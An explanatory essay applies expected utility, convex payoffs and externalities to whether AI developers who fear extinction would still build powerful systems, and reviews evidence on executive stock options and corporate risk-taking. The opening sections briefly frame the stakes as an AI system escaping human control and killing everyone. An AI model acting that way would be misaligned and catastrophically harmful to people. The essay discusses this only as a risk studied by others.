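# Convex private payoffs and bounded personal downside in high-stakes AI bets

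## The argument and the terms it uses

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other companies are trying to build AI systems that surpass people at almost every intellectual task. Some of the people doing this work believe such a system might escape human control and kill everyone, including themselves and their families. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals their makers intend, puts the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

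Many outsiders doubt that AI companies really fear what they are building. Baker (2026), in *The Big Whine*, compares them to a fertilizer maker that announces its product is a terrible carcinogen and then keeps producing it in bulk. Baker thinks anyone who really had that fear would shut the company down. Against such suspicions, Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, points out that several company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies to promote. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was debating them in 2013, while working outside the technology industry.

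Economics offers one possible explanation for why developers who sincerely fear AI would still build it. A person who decides whether to build a dangerous system may gain an enormous amount if it works. If it fails, that person can lose only one life and one fortune, however many other people die, and this limit is called a *bounded personal downside*. On this account, the developer may be neither lying nor confused, because the bet is good for the developer and bad for nearly everyone else. The opposing view is that selfish developers who believe in the danger should be very careful, because they cannot enjoy the gains if they die.

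### Terms

The *expected value* of a gamble is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. A coin toss that leaves someone with $40,000 on heads and $10,000 on tails has an expected value of $25,000.

*Utility* measures how good an outcome is for a person, or how strongly the person prefers it to the alternatives. It need not be proportional to money. If someone's utility is the square root of their wealth in dollars, $10,000 gives them a utility of 100 and $40,000 a utility of 200, so four times the money gives twice the utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines *expected utility* as a probability-weighted average of utilities. For a fair coin toss between $10,000 and $40,000, the expected utility is 150.

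A graph of that square root is *concave*, meaning it flattens as it rises. The first $10,000 adds 100 units of utility and the second adds only about 41. A *convex* curve steepens as it rises, and pay can have this shape. For example, a manager might receive a tenth of whatever a company is worth above $100 million, and nothing if it is worth less. If the company is certain to be worth exactly $100 million, the manager gets nothing. If the manager instead stakes the company on a coin toss between $50 million and $150 million, the company's expected value is still $100 million, but the manager's expected bonus rises to $2.5 million. Stock options produce this kind of *convex payoff*, in which the reward rises faster as results improve and falls little or not at all as they worsen.

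*Risk aversion* is a preference for a sure sum over a gamble with the same expected value. Concave utility produces it. The person with the square-root curve gets an expected utility of 150 from the toss between $10,000 and $40,000, and a sure $22,500 gives them the same utility. They would therefore give up as much as $2,500 of the toss's $25,000 expected value to avoid it. The same person can have both convex pay, which increases their appetite for risk, and concave utility, which reduces it. Their overall appetite depends on how sharply each curve bends.

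An *external cost* is a loss that falls on people other than the decision-maker. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes the general case, in which production or investment affects people outside the transaction and the price does not reflect that effect. The United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, gives the example of a power station whose smoke harms the health of people nearby. The operator pays the private costs, such as fuel and labour. The social cost is the private cost plus the external cost. In an invented example, the operator spends $60 to make electricity that sells for $70, and the smoke does $30 of damage to the neighbours. The operator earns $10, but the social cost is $90 for electricity worth $70 to its buyer, so society is $20 worse off.

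### The argument in five premises

With these terms in hand, the case for expecting reckless bets runs as follows.

1. The decision-maker's worst outcome is death or ruin, and it gets no worse for them as more people die.
2. Success would be worth a great deal to them personally, in wealth, power, fame or a longer life.
3. They weigh their own outcomes far above other people's.
4. Their choice affects whether or when the gamble goes ahead.
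5. They choose whatever maximises their own expected utility.

Conclusion: they will accept more risk than the people exposed to it would.

In a toy example, a person's life as it stands has a utility of 1 and death has a utility of 0. Success would improve a developer's life by 10%, to 1.1, and an ordinary bystander's by 1%, to 1.01, but the system has a 5% chance of killing everyone. The developer's expected utility from going ahead is 0.95 × 1.1, or 1.045, which is higher than the 1 from stopping, so the developer goes ahead. The bystander's expected utility is only 0.95 × 1.01, or about 0.96, so the bystander would refuse.

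The bystander's downside is bounded too, since each person can lose at most their own life. The limit on personal loss therefore cannot by itself set the developer apart from the public, and in this example the developer's larger prize does so. The limit matters when we compare the developer with someone who adds up everybody's losses. With about 8 billion people alive, a 5% chance of extinction means 400 million expected deaths, but a purely selfish developer counts only their own share, which is one-twentieth of a death.

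People who write about AI risk have made the argument for years, usually without expressing it mathematically. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an essay in *New Scientist*, suggests that many people might deploy a system with a 99% chance of making them fabulously rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control and killing everyone. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, compares the problem to carbon emissions, where the emitter's incentives don't reflect most of the damage. Carlsmith observes that the risks a less than fully altruistic developer would accept are quite different from those society as a whole would accept.

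A developer can care about humanity's future and still deploy a model that might end it. In *Incentives to create AI systems known to pose extinction risks* (AI Impacts, 2022), Katja Grace imagines someone who must either deploy the largest model yet or cancel the project. They think there is a 1% chance that the model is the dangerous one, and they value humanity's future a lot, but less than ten times as much as their own career. The expected loss from deploying is therefore less than a tenth of a career (1% of ten careers), while cancelling would severely damage their career, so they deploy. This result depends heavily on how much they value humanity's future relative to their career. Someone who valued it at a thousand careers would face an expected loss of ten careers and would cancel.

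Grace's example also shows that premises 1 and 3 depend on each other. A parent's worst outcome gets worse if their children die too, and someone who cares about a whole country can lose even more. The personal downside stops growing only once it includes everyone the decision-maker cares about, so its size depends partly on how selfish that person is.

Developers who take extreme risks with AI may not be acting selfishly. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) worries about utilitarians at AI companies, who judge acts by the total wellbeing they produce. Hendrycks suggests that some of them imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Such a person could care intensely about others and still take the gamble. A developer's willingness to run an extreme risk is therefore weak evidence of selfishness, and making developers less selfish would not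 reliably make them more cautious.

Premise 5 assumes that developers choose by calculating their own expected utility. Maximising expected utility is well established as a standard of rational choice. A companion entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), describes it as the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. The entry also lists imprecise probabilities among the main challenges to the theory, and this challenge applies here because nobody can put precise odds on the bet. The premise is less secure as a description of how people actually choose. In *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares consider the cynical explanation that developers expect someone to build the technology anyway and might as well get rich first. They think this has a little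 truth but is overstated. They prefer the explanations that researchers have grown used to talking about enormous risks, that founders are selected for optimism, and that many who say AI could end the world do not feel that belief the way one feels the need to look before crossing a road. Any of these could lead a developer to keep building without calculating private advantage.

### The survival stake

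The case for expecting caution starts from the same self-interested developer. A factory owner can avoid the smoke by living upwind, but an AI developer would die in an extinction along with the customers, and would lose the fortune, the company and the public's admiration. Even a developer with no altruism therefore has a strong reason to avoid the disaster. Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took this view in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, where he expected the institutions that develop AI to take care because they would suffer from extinction as much as anybody.

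Carlsmith compares AI risk to climate change but sees an important difference. A developer's own share of the damage from an AI catastrophe could be very large, and in some cases immediate, whereas an emitter's share of climate damage is generally small and arrives late.

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much a selfish person should pay to avoid such a risk. United States agencies value an average American's life at roughly $10 million when they write safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000, more than the country's annual output per person (about $85,000). Jones then builds a model in which people care only about their own lives and not about future generations. In most of the scenarios considered, they still want to spend at least 1% of national income every year on making AI less likely to kill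 them. This shows that self-interest alone can be a strong motive for caution. However, Jones takes it as given that AI is coming and estimates what safety is worth, so the model does not settle whether a particular person should build AI.

Concave utility strengthens the point for the very rich. Another billion dollars may add very little to the life of someone who already has several billion, but extinction would end that life. In the toy calculation, the developer accepted a 5% risk of extinction because success would improve their life by 10%. If success improved it by only 1%, as it does for the bystander, the developer would refuse the gamble too. On this view, wealth should make people more careful with AI, because they gain less from success and risk losing a more comfortable life.

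### What would have to be true

Both arguments can start from the same selfish person and the same 5%, so which one holds depends on facts about the bet. One such fact is how much success would improve the developer's own wellbeing. If success brings only more money to someone already rich, the risk to their survival should usually outweigh it. A longer life could justify more risk, because it is the same kind of good as what the developer stands to lose. Jones notes that earlier work on the same trade-off found that relatively large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. The value of power and glory is harder to estimate. Carlsmith points out that many people have knowingly risked death for them, and for military victory or scientific discovery, so the fact that a gamble might kill the gambler is poor evidence that nobody will take it.

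The survival stake also depends on timing and severity, and is strongest when failure kills the developer promptly. Grace argues that in many scenarios the harm would take decades to arrive, so the developer would have time to enjoy the proceeds, and an older developer might die before the catastrophe. Baker thinks AI could also cause a great many catastrophes that humanity would survive but the company responsible would not. If a system kills a million strangers, its developer may lose a fortune and a reputation but survive. In that case the developer's loss is limited to ruin, other people bear most of the harm, and the developer's fear of death gives the public little protection.

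The developer's *added risk* is the increase in the chance of catastrophe caused by their going ahead, given what others would do anyway. If a developer could stop the gamble by declining to build, the whole risk to their life comes from their choice to build, whereas a developer whose rivals will build regardless may face nearly the same danger either way. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a race in which each side compares going first with letting the other go first. A catastrophe would harm both sides whichever of them caused it, so that harm cancels out of the comparison and the choice depends on the prize. Tan contrasts this with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in which the race has not yet begun and mutual restraint can hold if the harm from a system escaping its makers' intentions exceeds the advantage of being first. The survival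 stake therefore depends a good deal on whether the developer believes that stopping would change anything. This also complicates Premise 4, because the less influence a developer has on the outcome, the less they risk by going ahead and the less their going ahead matters to everyone else.

Finally, the fear of death restrains only developers who believe they might die. A developer who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in ten thousand, when it is really one in ten, will go ahead with a clear conscience, even without an unusual appetite for risk. A developer's stake in surviving therefore protects the public only if the developer both cares about surviving and judges the danger roughly correctly. The argument from private gain doesn't depend on such an error, because a developer who knows the odds and dislikes them can still take the bet if the prize is large enough.

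## When convex pay makes a person take more risk

A developer whose shares could multiply in value if AI works has a payoff much like a stock option's. Someone who can sell their option will want more risk, as people often assume, but someone who has to keep it may not, especially if they own little else.

### Why volatility makes an option more valuable

A *call option* is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, the *strike price*, on a set date. Suppose a call on one share has a strike price of $100. If the share is worth $140 on that date, the holder buys it for $100, sells it for $140 and makes $40. If it is worth $60, the holder leaves the option unused and gets nothing.

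*Volatility* measures how widely a price swings. Suppose the share trades at $100 today and will finish at either $90 or $110, with equal odds. The call then pays nothing or $10, an average of $5. If the share will finish at $60 or $140, its average final price is still $100, but the call pays nothing or $40, an average of $20. Higher volatility therefore raises the holder's average payoff without lowering the minimum, which stays at zero.

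If borrowing costs nothing, those averages are also the market prices of the two calls. A trader can copy the $5 call by borrowing $45, adding $5, and buying half a share for $50. If the share rises to $110, the half-share is worth $55, which leaves $10 after the loan is repaid. If the share falls to $90, the half-share is worth $45, just enough to repay the loan. The copy pays the same as the call in both cases, so the call should also sell for $5. Copying the $20 call takes a $30 loan and $20 of the trader's own money. Neither calculation depends on the trader's attitude to risk.

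### Gambling with borrowed money

The argument that option-like payoffs encourage gambling owes much to *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976), which analysed why companies issue both debt and shares. Jensen and Meckling thought nobody would lend $100 million to a company whose owner had put in only $10,000. Such an owner would be drawn to projects with a tiny chance of an enormous payoff, because the lenders would bear most of the cost of failure. Jensen and Meckling compared the owner's position to playing poker with borrowed money, with liability limited to a very small stake.

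The owner of an indebted company in effect holds a call option on it, with the debt as the strike price. If the company is worth more than the debt, the owner repays the lenders and keeps the rest. If it is worth less, the owner hands it to the lenders.

Suppose a company owes $100 million. A safe project would make it worth $110 million for certain, which leaves the owner with $10 million. A risky project would make it worth either $50 million or $150 million, with equal odds. The risky project lowers the company's average value by $10 million, but it raises the owner's average take from $10 million to $25 million. The lenders' average repayment falls from $100 million to $75 million. Jensen and Meckling add that lenders who see this coming will pay less for the company's debt, so the owner bears the cost.

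In their example, the owner picks the project and can then sell the shares. Because the market price of the shares rises with volatility, the owner can choose the riskier project and sell at the higher price without bearing the risk. They leave the owner's need to spread risk for a later part of the analysis.

### An option the holder has to keep

Companies began to grant options to managers partly because managers seemed too cautious. A manager whose job and savings both depend on one company may turn down risky projects that its shareholders, who own many companies, would like. But *Robust Portfolios and Weak Incentives in Long-Run Investments* (Guasoni, Muhle-Karbe and Xing, 2013) points out that a manager usually can't sell these options or make bets that offset them. The manager therefore cares about the option's private value, which is the guaranteed sum they would accept in exchange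 for it. For a risk-averse manager, that sum may be well below the market price and may not rise with volatility.

Suppose a manager's utility is the logarithm of their wealth, a common way to represent concave utility. They hold one call option with a strike price of $100, plus other wealth, *w*. A safe project would take the share price to $110, so the call would pay $10. A risky project would take it to $80 or $140 with equal odds, so the call would pay nothing or $40. The average share price is $110 either way, but the risky project doubles the call's average payout to $20.

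With log utility, an even gamble between two levels of wealth is worth the square root of their product. The manager therefore prefers the risky project if *w*(*w* + 40) is greater than (*w* + 10)². This simplifies to 20*w* > 100, so the manager chooses it only if *w* is more than $5.

| Other wealth | Wealth after the safe project | Wealth after the risky project | Sure sum the risky project is worth |
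|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $12 | $2 or $42 | $9.17 |
| $5 | $15 | $5 or $45 | $15 |
| $20 | $30 | $20 or $60 | $34.64 |

If the option ends up worthless, a person with $20 in the bank is disappointed, but a person with $2 is close to ruin. Doubling the average payout isn't enough to make up for that risk.

An option can make a person more cautious than an ordinary share would. Suppose the risky project's good result is $155 instead of $140. A manager with $2 and one ordinary share would take it, because an even chance of $82 or $157 is worth $113.46 to them and the safe project gives $112. If that manager holds the call instead of the share, the risky project leaves them with $2 or $57. That chance is worth $10.68 to them, so they choose the safe project, which leaves them with $12.

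### Ross's condition

In *Compensation, Incentives, and the Duality of Risk Aversion and Riskiness* (2004), Stephen Ross worked out exactly when a pay schedule makes a person less risk-averse. Let *x* be the result of the business and *f*(*x*) the wealth the schedule leaves the person with. Let *A* be their *absolute risk aversion*, a measure of how much they dislike a small gamble of a given size in dollars. It equals −*U*″/*U*′, where *U* is their utility function, *U*′ its slope and *U*″ the rate at which that slope changes. Ross compares someone who receives *f*(*x*) with the same person receiving *x* directly. The schedule makes them less risk-averse if and only if, at every *x*,

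*f*″(*x*)/*f*′(*x*) ≥ *A*(*f*(*x*)) × *f*′(*x*) − *A*(*x*)

The left side measures how sharply the pay schedule curves upward. A convex schedule makes it positive, but that isn't enough, because it has to exceed whatever is on the right. Rearranging the condition gives three terms whose sum must be at least zero:

- The *convexity effect*, *f*″/*f*′, favours risk when pay curves upward, since gains then grow faster than losses.
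- The *translation effect*, *A*(*x*) − *A*(*f*), comes from moving the person to a different level of wealth. Most economists assume that people mind a $1,000 gamble less as they get richer. A schedule that makes someone richer then favours risk, and one that makes them poorer favours caution.
- The *magnification effect*, *A*(*f*) × (1 − *f*′), depends on how far the person's wealth moves when the business result moves by a dollar. If it moves by more than a dollar, every gamble becomes a bigger one and the person grows more cautious.

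The manager who swapped a share for a call became more cautious through the translation effect, because the swap left them much poorer. Giving the manager in the table a second call shows the magnification effect. The safe project then pays $20 and the risky one pays nothing or $80, so the wealth needed to make the risky project worthwhile doubles from $5 to $10. A manager with $8 would choose the risky project with one call and the safe project with two.

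Ross found that a floor under losses encourages risk more reliably than a call option does. Suppose a person owns a share and someone else promises to make up any fall below $100. Their wealth now curves upward at the floor, they are never poorer than before, and changes in the share price never move their wealth by more than they used to. The convexity, translation and magnification effects therefore all favour risk, or at least don't discourage it. If the person instead adds a call to the share, the convexity and translation effects still favour risk, but above the strike price each dollar's movement in the share moves their wealth by two dollars. This magnification discourages risk, so the overall effect depends on the person.

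If someone would prefer a gamble to a sure sum without a floor, they'll still prefer it with one, because the floor can only improve the gamble's bad results. (If the floor lifts the sure sum too, the gamble still can't leave them with less.) This is true whatever the shape of their utility curve. *How Important are Risk-Taking Incentives in Executive Compensation?* (Dittmann, Yu and Zhang, 2016) calculates the best contract for a risk-averse chief executive whom shareholders want to take more risk. That contract also protects the executive from losses when results are bad. It is convex only for middling results and becomes concave for good ones. The model, calibrated to data on 1,707 chief executives, explained real contracts much better than one without risk-taking incentives.

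A promise to make up losses below $100 works as a floor because $100 is a tolerable outcome, whereas death is the worst outcome on a selfish person's own scale. Death therefore spares them nothing they would otherwise have feared for themselves. It cuts off only the harm to everybody else, which a selfish person wasn't counting anyway, so Premise 1 doesn't make the developer's own death any easier to risk. Limited liability, the legal rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested, is closer to the floor in Ross's analysis because the shareholders are alive afterwards.

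Guasoni and colleagues give a formula for pay schedules in which pay is the business result raised to some power *α*, so that pay is convex if *α* is above 1. They measure the manager's risk aversion by a number *γ*, which is 0 for someone indifferent to risk, 1 for someone with log utility and higher for someone more risk-averse. If the manager has no other wealth, the pay schedule changes *γ* to *αγ* + 1 − *α*. With *α* at 1.5, a manager with a *γ* of 0.5 moves to 0.25 and becomes bolder, while one with a *γ* of 3 moves to 4 and becomes more cautious. Guasoni and colleagues think *γ* is typically above 1, in which case concave pay would make managers bolder.

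These results don't settle whether convex pay makes a person take more risk or less. Shue and Townsend (2017), in *How do Quasi-Random Option Grants Affect CEO Risk-Taking?*, therefore call the effect theoretically ambiguous for risk-averse chief executives and study it using company data.

### A fund manager with one option

Real managers can also adjust their investments over time. Carpenter (2000), in *Does Option Compensation Increase Managerial Risk Appetite?*, studied a risk-averse fund manager who is paid with a call option on the fund and can trade continuously until the payment date. If the fund finishes only slightly above the strike price, the option pays almost nothing, so the manager trades to make the fund finish either well above the strike price or worthless. NYU Stern's lecture slides, *Managerial Risk Incentives*, give the calculation. For a manager with log utility, $10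 of other wealth and one call on the whole fund with a strike price of $100, it implies that the fund should finish at either zero or more than about $172.

Carpenter's manager becomes reckless as the fund's value approaches zero, raising its volatility without limit. When the fund is very far ahead, though, the manager takes about as much risk as they would with their own money, and sometimes less. Suppose the same fund stands at $200 just before the payment date. The manager is due $100 from the option and has another $10. If the fund fell 10%, the manager would lose $20 of this $110, or 18%, whereas someone who owned the fund would lose 10%. To offset this, the manager holds only 55% as much in risky assets as they would if the $200 were their own. Carpenter also found that giving the manager more options makes them reduce the fund's volatility.

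All of this assumes that the manager cannot hedge. According to the slides, a manager who could make outside trades equivalent to selling the option would choose as much volatility as possible to raise its price. So the simple claim that options encourage risk-taking is right for people who can cash out. How far it applies to a particular developer depends on how much of their wealth they have already moved out of the company and whether they can sell before the danger becomes apparent.

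### Later rounds and one-time bets

Hedge funds usually pay their managers a share of any rise above the fund's previous peak, known as its *high-water mark*. Each new peak raises the mark, so the contract resembles a series of call options with rising strike prices. In *High-water marks*, Panageas and Westerfield (2009) studied a manager who has such a contract with no fixed end date and is risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average pay. This manager keeps a constant fraction of the fund in risky assets and the rest in safe ones, rather than taking the unlimited risk that risk-neutrality might suggest. Panageas and Westerfield conclude that option-like pay leads managers to seek risk only when their horizon is also finite.

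The restraint comes from what the manager expects to earn later. Suppose a risk-neutral manager gets a new option every year and chooses between two projects. The safe one pays them $10. The risky one is equally likely to pay $40 or nothing, and if it pays nothing they lose the job. In the last year they gamble, because gambling pays $20 on average. With two years left they are indifferent, because playing safe gives $10 now and $20 next year, while gambling gives an average of $20 now and an even chance of next year's $20. With three years left, playing safe is worth $40 and gambling only $35. The pay is equally convex every year, but the manager gambles only when the job is nearly over.

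The strength of this restraint depends on what happens to the manager after a failure. Drechsler (2010), in *Risk Choice Under High-Water Marks*, extends the model so that investors can dismiss managers after large losses, who then have a fallback such as starting a new fund. Managers with a poor fallback, or with investors who dismiss them quickly, take less risk as losses mount. Managers with a good fallback and patient investors take more risk to try to recover. Regular management fees, which a fund pays whether or not it reaches a new peak, make managers more careful because they give them more to protect. Lan, Wang and Yang (2013), in *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, estimate that management fees make up most of the total value of hedge fund fees.

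A long horizon also weakens the incentive from a single option. Guasoni and colleagues show that if the strike price stays fixed while the fund keeps growing, the option's private value becomes negligible compared with the manager's wealth. Its market value rises with the length of the horizon, so judging the incentive by the option's price would wrongly suggest that it grows stronger.

A developer who thinks the first company to build superintelligence will win everything is in roughly the same position as the manager in the last year. With no later contracts to protect, the developer would lose the restraint that Panageas and Westerfield found. That makes the one-time bet more dangerous than an ordinary business risk, at least if failure means only that the company collapses. Its founder would probably still be rich and might be able to start another one, and that kind of fallback leads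 Drechsler's managers to gamble.

Extinction is different because the developer loses the rest of their life as well as the company. Even the last bet of a career can put decades of life at stake, and the risk of losing them discourages gambling, as the risk of losing future pay did for the manager in the three-year example. The lack of later rounds therefore removes only part of the restraint, and what remains is stronger for someone who expects a long and pleasant life without the bet.

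It's also unclear how often developers face a one-time bet. AI companies release one model after another, and a company that expects to profit from the next ten has a reason to avoid causing a catastrophe with this one. That reason would weaken if its leaders came to think that one particular model would be decisive, or that the company would soon be unable to compete.

### Convex in money or convex in utility

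A payoff can be *convex in money*, when the dollars a person receives curve upward as the outcome improves, or *convex in utility*, when their wellbeing does. Options are always convex in money, but the example of the manager with $2 shows that they need not be convex in utility.

Utility can be convex even when pay is ordinary. Suppose someone with $50,000 will die without an operation that costs $100,000. A double-or-nothing coin toss is linear in money, since they could win exactly as much as they could lose. But they should take it, because winning would pay for the operation, and nothing they could buy with $50,000 matters nearly as much as staying alive.

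Premise 2, that success would be worth a great deal to the decision-maker, requires a large gain in utility, whatever the gain in dollars. On the toy scale where life as it stands is worth 1 and death 0, a 5% risk of death is worth taking if success would raise a person's utility by more than about 5.3% (0.05 ÷ 0.95). At a 50% risk, success would have to add more utility than death takes away, so utility would have to be convex across the three outcomes. At a 5% risk, utility can flatten considerably and the bet may still be worth taking.

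A hundredfold rise in a founder's shares may therefore not meet premise 2 if the founder is already rich. Power, fame or a longer life could meet it if the founder can get them only by winning, much as the patient could get the operation only with the full $100,000.

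## Evidence on stock options and corporate risk-taking

In theory, options can make a risk-averse executive either bolder or more cautious. Researchers have reported since at least the 1980s that companies that pay their chief executives heavily in options tend to have more volatile shares. This correlation doesn't prove that the options caused the risk. A drug company with a dozen uncertain products may grant options because it wants an executive who will pursue them, and its shares would swing widely however it paid that person. Bold people may also look for jobs that pay in options.

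Gormley, Matsa and Milbourn (2013), in *CEO Compensation and Corporate Risk*, found direct evidence that boards adjust pay to suit the risks a company faces. They studied companies in industries whose workers had handled a chemical that the United States government later listed as a carcinogen. Each listing raised the chance of lawsuits and costly regulation. Boards responded almost at once by giving chief executives new pay that depended less on the share price and its volatility. Since risk affects pay, comparing the two can't show how much pay affects risk. To measure that, researchers need option grants to change for reasons unrelated to the company's prospects.

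### Grants that grew on a schedule

Shue and Townsend found two such reasons in the pay of chief executives at S&P 1500 companies, a broad group of listed American firms, between 1992 and 2010. Many of these companies set their option grants for two or more years at a time. A *fixed-value* plan grants options worth the same amount each year, while a *fixed-number* plan grants the same number of options each year, so the grant becomes more valuable when the share price rises. In one illustration, both plans start with 28,128 options worth $1 million. If the share price rises by 20% a year, the third grant is worth $1.44 million under the fixed-number plan and still $1 million under the fixed-value plan.

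The first test uses only fixed-value plans. Executive pay tends to rise over time, but a fixed-value grant can't grow until the plan ends, so it usually jumps when the next plan starts. An executive might renegotiate early if the company's prospects changed, and those prospects, rather than the new grant, could then explain a change in risk. Shue and Townsend therefore predicted each start date from the length of the previous plan. For example, an executive whose plans began in 1990 and 1992 would be due a new one in 1994. In the predicted years, grants grew about 15% more than in other years, and share-price volatility also rose. In predicted years when the grant did not grow, volatility did not change significantly.

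The second test uses years in the middle of a plan. When shares across an industry rise, executives on fixed-number plans get more valuable grants and executives on fixed-value plans don't. If volatility then rises more at the fixed-number companies, the more valuable grants are a likely cause. This assumes that the two groups of companies would otherwise have reacted alike to a rising market, and Shue and Townsend found that they did in years when the same executives were on neither plan.

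In both tests, a 10% larger grant raised the volatility of the company's shares by a similar amount, between 2.8% and 4.2%. The typical company's volatility was 29% a year, so this is an increase of roughly one percentage point. The estimate is a net effect, combining any caution the options produced with the added risk-taking. Most earlier studies had isolated the convexity of an executive's pay, which theory already predicts will encourage risk when everything else stays the same.

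Nearly half of the extra volatility came from borrowing. Debt makes shares more volatile even when the business doesn't change. If a company worth $100 million has no debt and loses 10% of its value, its shareholders lose 10%. If it owes $50 million, they lose 20%. Shue and Townsend found no clear effect on investment, but they measured how much companies spent, not how risky the projects were. They therefore have much better evidence that options led executives to borrow more than that options led them to do more dangerous things.

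### The accounting change of 2005

Until 2005, most American companies could grant options without recording any cost in their accounts. The accounting rule FAS 123R ended this advantage, and companies granted fewer options. Hayes, Lemmon and Qiu (2012) estimate in *Stock Options and Managerial Incentives for Risk Taking* that options fell by about 17 percentage points as a share of chief executives' pay. If options encourage risk-taking, this cut should have made companies safer, but Hayes and colleagues found little sign that it did.

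Shue and Townsend consider the rule change a poor test. Many companies replaced the options with shares, which also affect how much risk a cautious executive will accept. Often the executive received the shares only if the company met a performance target, so the payoff still resembled an option's. The rule also applied to every company at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison. Gormley and colleagues add that companies had expected the change for years, and that more than a hundred had voluntarily started counting options as a cost as early as 2002.

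Other researchers compared companies that had relied heavily on options before the rule change with companies that had not. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang, in *CEO Compensation Incentives and Playing It Safe*, found that the heavy users reduced their risk by about 8% relative to the others. They measured risk by the mix of businesses a company ran, because share prices also move for reasons an executive can't control. The heavy users opened safer lines of business and closed riskier ones, but their total investment changed little. Bakke, Mahmudi, Fernando and colleagues (2016), in *The Causal Effect of Option Pay on Corporate Risk*, found a similar shift among oil and gas producers. Those that had paid their chief executives in options hedged far more after the rule change than comparable firms did.

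Carline and colleagues' result suggests a way that Shue and Townsend could have missed riskier projects, since a company can spend the same amount on a safer or a riskier business. But it is weaker evidence of cause, because companies that relied heavily on options before 2005 probably differed from the rest in other ways, and the two groups might have diverged even without the new rule.

### How executives respond to a new danger

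Gormley and colleagues also used the carcinogen listings to test how pay affects risk-taking. They measured each executive's *vega*, which is how much the executive's holdings would gain in value if the share price became slightly more volatile. Boards had set this pay before the government listed a chemical, so the new danger could not have influenced it.

After a listing, a company's shares became more volatile, and chief executives could offset some of this by paying down debt, saving cash or buying unrelated businesses. Executives with a high vega did less of all three and made smaller cuts to research. The rise in the variance of a company's share returns was about 50% larger if its executive's vega was one standard deviation higher. The result held when the researchers controlled for fixed differences between executives, such as some being bolder than others, and for how each one's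 age and tenure might have shaped the response.

This is closer to an AI developer's situation than a change in accounting rules is, because each company learned that something it already did could kill people. But Gormley and colleagues studied how executives handled the threat to the company's finances, not whether a high vega made them slower to protect the workers.

### When more options bring more caution

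New option grants seem to have less effect when executives already hold many options. Shue and Townsend divided executives into thirds by the size of their new grants relative to the options they already held. A new grant affected volatility three to five times as much in the top third as in the bottom third.

Billings, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?*, looked for the point where the effect reverses. They used spending on research and development as a sign of risk-taking, because research often fails. Across about 18,000 yearly observations of American companies, research spending rose with vega when vega was low, but rose more slowly and eventually declined at higher levels. In the fifth of cases where vega jumped most in a single year, research spending fell over the next three years by 23% relative to its level before the jump.

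The pattern appeared mainly among executives who had the most wealth in their own company's shares and options. That fits Carpenter's model, in which a fund manager given more options reduces volatility. The pattern was weaker when Billings and colleagues followed the same executive at the same company over time. The 23% figure also comes from a simple before-and-after comparison. They measured research spending as a share of the company's assets, so some of the fall may reflect growth in assets.

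A rising share price can have a similar effect, because it gives option holders something to lose. Chief Executive's *Stock Market's Rise May Be Producing Crop of Very Cautious CEOs* describes a study in the *Academy of Management Journal* of executives with large paper gains on their options. Such gains may sharply reduce risk-taking.

### Big losses and very large awards

Extra risk can still be good for shareholders if the gains outweigh the losses. Sanders and Hambrick (2007), in *Swinging for the fences*, found that option-heavy pay was associated with both big gains and big losses, but more often with big losses. They measured the share of the chief executive's pay that came from options over three years at 950 companies. They recorded each company's investment in the fourth year and its performance in the fifth, compared with what its size, industry and recent results would predict.

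According to BYU's summary of the study, among companies where options made up at least half of the executive's pay, 10.1% had extreme losses for shareholders and 6.8% had extreme gains. For return on assets, 6.9% had extreme losses and 3.9% had extreme gains. Where options made up a fifth of pay or less, extreme gains for shareholders were more common than extreme losses.

Chief executives who owned large amounts of their company's stock did not produce such lopsided losses. Sanders and Hambrick think this is because shareholders lose money when the share price falls. The two suspect that executives with many options look for the biggest possible win and give little thought to the odds.

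However, Sanders and Hambrick compared companies that had chosen their own pay policies, so some of the pattern may come from the kind of company that grants a lot of options. They also found that companies with option-heavy pay invested more, but Shue and Townsend did not clearly find this link in their stronger tests.

Since Tesla gave Elon Musk an enormous pay award in 2018, some boards have offered executives much more extreme bets. Fortune (2025) describes "moonshot" awards as pay that depends almost entirely on meeting targets that look impossible. A "mega grant" is a very large award of shares or options, whatever the conditions.

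*Swinging for the Fences* (Larcker, Seru and Tayan, 2026) followed 40 awards made between 2016 and 2022 to 28 chief executives other than Musk, each of whom received at least $100 million in expected value. Some awards were ordinary shares that the executive received after a few years, but most required the company to hit performance targets. Larcker and colleagues compare the awards with options whose strike price is far above the current share price. An executive earns very little from moderate success, so one who expects to miss the target has a reason to gamble.

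The median payout from the completed awards was 25% of the expected value, and five of the 16 chief executives received nothing. The median company's shares fell by 27.5% over the life of the award, while the median return on the S&P 500 over the same periods was 32.9%.

Gordon (2026), in *Update on COVID-Era Moonshot Awards*, found much the same in 20 of the largest awards from 2020 and 2021. The median award required the share price to rise by 391% before it paid in full. By December 2025, three executives had earned the full amount. Ten other awards had ended early because the executive resigned, the company merged or went bankrupt, or the company and executive dropped the award.

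Neither study measured the risks these executives took, so neither shows that the targets made them reckless. Many of the companies were already struggling. Among the 15 in Larcker and colleagues' sample with a long enough trading history, the median company had trailed the market by 33 percentage points in the three years before the award. Larcker and colleagues also point out that an award may stop motivating anyone once its targets are clearly out of reach, and that the board then comes under pressure to offer easier ones. An executive who expects easier targets to follow has less to lose by missing the original ones.

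### Harm to workers and customers

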